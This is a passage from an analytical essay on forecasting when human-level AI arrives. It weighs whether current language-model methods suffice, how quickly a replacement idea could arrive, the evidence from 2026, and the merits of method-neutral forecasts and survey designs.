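Researchers would still have to turn the idea into a working system. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer, but Alexander says companies spent most of that time scaling up, which they would not have to repeat. The chips, data centres and money would already be available for any new approach that a leading company was willing to back.

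How much this matters can be seen by putting his figures into the equation for w. If the world needs an idea as important as deep learning and then five years to develop it, the idea has to arrive by 2030, which has a 20% chance. That is the figure used in the first table, where the forecast ranges from 32% to 74% depending on w. If an idea as important as the transformer is enough and companies can use it at once, the figure is 50%:

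| w | Slow replacement (20%) | Quick replacement (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 74% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 56% |

If a replacement comes quickly, the gap between the top and bottom rows shrinks from 42 points to 21. So if Alexander is right, the choice of method matters about half as much to the date.

However, Lindy's law is a weak basis for this conclusion, because it is a base rate calculated from a single interval and the forecaster has to decide which past ideas count. Alexander's list has no landmark between 1967 and 2010. Somebody who applied the rule in 2009 would have given the next big idea about a 2% chance of arriving within a year, and it arrived in 2010. Human-level AI might also need more than one new idea. If it needs two as important as the transformer, and researchers pursue them independently, the chance of having both by 2035 is 25%. Alexander expects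 faster progress than the rule implies, because there are far more AI researchers than there used to be and AI systems will increasingly help them.

The claim that a new approach would be able to use today's resources is stronger, but it depends on how different the approach is. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that researchers have yet to discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which the human brain shows is possible, and that it will need remarkably little computation to train. If so, today's data centres would be more than adequate. A reply points out that a simple idea can still take a long time to develop. An explanation of the core of modern language models would fit in about 30 pages, but it took many years of research to turn that core into today's systems. The reply adds that developers may be able to combine a new approach with language models, which would make the change more gradual.

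Alexander also argues that companies have little reason to risk a new approach while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried existing proposals, and then progress at the old rate. This assumes that one of those proposals works. They might need years of development if the leading companies had neglected them until then, though start-ups such as LeCun's reduce that risk.

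### What the results of 2026 have tested

The forum post claimed in November 2025 that scaling was "running out of steam". METR later found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, which we would not expect if scaling were close to its limit.

Another argument in the post was that nobody could point to one correct and novel scientific or academic idea in the trillions of words that language models had produced. If even one of OpenAI's claimed solutions to open mathematical problems is correct and new, the models have now produced such an idea, which would be good evidence against the post's claim that they barely go beyond their training data. It would be weaker evidence about how quickly they learn, because a model can search for a proof for a long time and check its steps, while a new employee has to learn from a few corrections.

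Sarma and colleagues suggest a more demanding test: whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train do better on tasks unlike anything in their training data. Their examples include reasoning about causes and long problems with many steps. They say nobody knows how to design a test that reliably distinguishes this kind of generalisation from a clever use of familiar patterns. Until such a test exists, high scores in mathematics and programming raise w but can't bring it close to 1.

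It is also unclear whether the progress of 2026 counts as scaling. Alexander's list of landmarks includes the reasoning methods of 2024, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. A critic who said in 2023 that scaling would not be enough could say that the companies needed a new idea and found one, while a supporter could call the same change a refinement of the existing method. The value of w depends on which description is right, so anyone asking for w should say which changes would still count as "current methods".

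METR's investigation also bears on whether methods other than language models could produce human-level AI. If AI can help researchers find and test new approaches as well as improve existing models, human-level AI becomes more likely by 2035 even if language models never reach it themselves. Sarma and colleagues describe a view that would limit this effect, which is that current systems cannot make the conceptual leaps needed to invent their own replacements. That question is still open while AI does so little research entirely by itself, but faster coding and experiments would help human researchers either way.

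Alexander's prediction of a quick recovery has not had a test, because the leading companies have not yet hit a wall.

### Forecasting without naming a method

The best argument for technology-neutral forecasts is that people have been poor judges of which method would succeed. Müller and Bostrom's respondents ranked cognitive science above neural networks in 2012–13, and 29% selected brain emulation. Metaculus forecasters now give brain emulation a 1% chance of being the first successful route. The respondents' wrong guesses about methods did not make their median date of 2040 wrong, because the question let any method count. Forecasts tied to brain emulation would now be of little use. Technology forecasters drew envelope curves across several approaches for the same reason.

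The main cost is that neutral forecasts are hard to check before the date arrives. Cotra's model assumed a route, so within five years Crox could check its inputs against real data. Nobody can take apart a survey's date of 2047 in the same way. Separating the methods also makes a failed prediction more informative. Suppose a forecaster starts with w = 0.5 and the 80% and 20% used above. If human-level AI has not arrived by the end of 2035, her new value of w should be

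(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2.

If human-level AI has not arrived by the date she expected, a forecaster who made a separate forecast for each method can conclude that current methods are probably not enough and adjust her later dates. She could not draw that conclusion from a single forecast that combined the methods.

The best reply is that early signs can also be neutral about method. AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to fold laundry or wire a house, and any kind of machine could pass. METR's time horizon could in principle apply to any system that can attempt the tasks. Such measures let forecasters check progress every year without tying the final date to a method. They work less well if the successful method performs badly until shortly before it succeeds, as *Foom & Doom 1* predicts, but in that case forecasts based on language models would give no warning either.

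Another weakness of forecasts that name no method is that the meaning of the target can drift. Only the definition of the ability fixes the event, and people adjust that definition as machines improve, as Cotra did when she revised her date. Forecasters can prevent this by keeping the wording fixed, as AI Impacts has largely done since 2016, but a test named in the wording can become obsolete, as the Loebner Prize did for Metaculus. Naming a method doesn't avoid the problem, because forecasters then have to define both the ability and the method, and the meaning of "current methods" has changed at least as quickly as that of "AGI".

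The hardest weakness to detect in a forecast is an unstated assumption about which method will succeed. Someone who thinks only of language models may give an 80% chance of human-level AI by 2035, when she would have said 50% had she considered that they might fall short. Readers can't tell from the 80% that she left out that possibility.

A survey could measure the problem by asking one random group for the chance of human-level AI by 2035 and another for the three numbers in the equation: w, the chance if current methods suffice, and the chance if they do not. If the direct answers were much higher than the chance calculated from the three numbers, respondents were probably overlooking the possibility that current methods fail. If they were much lower, respondents may have been overlooking how soon a replacement could come. AI Impacts already assigns different questions to respondents at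 random, so it could run this test in its next round.
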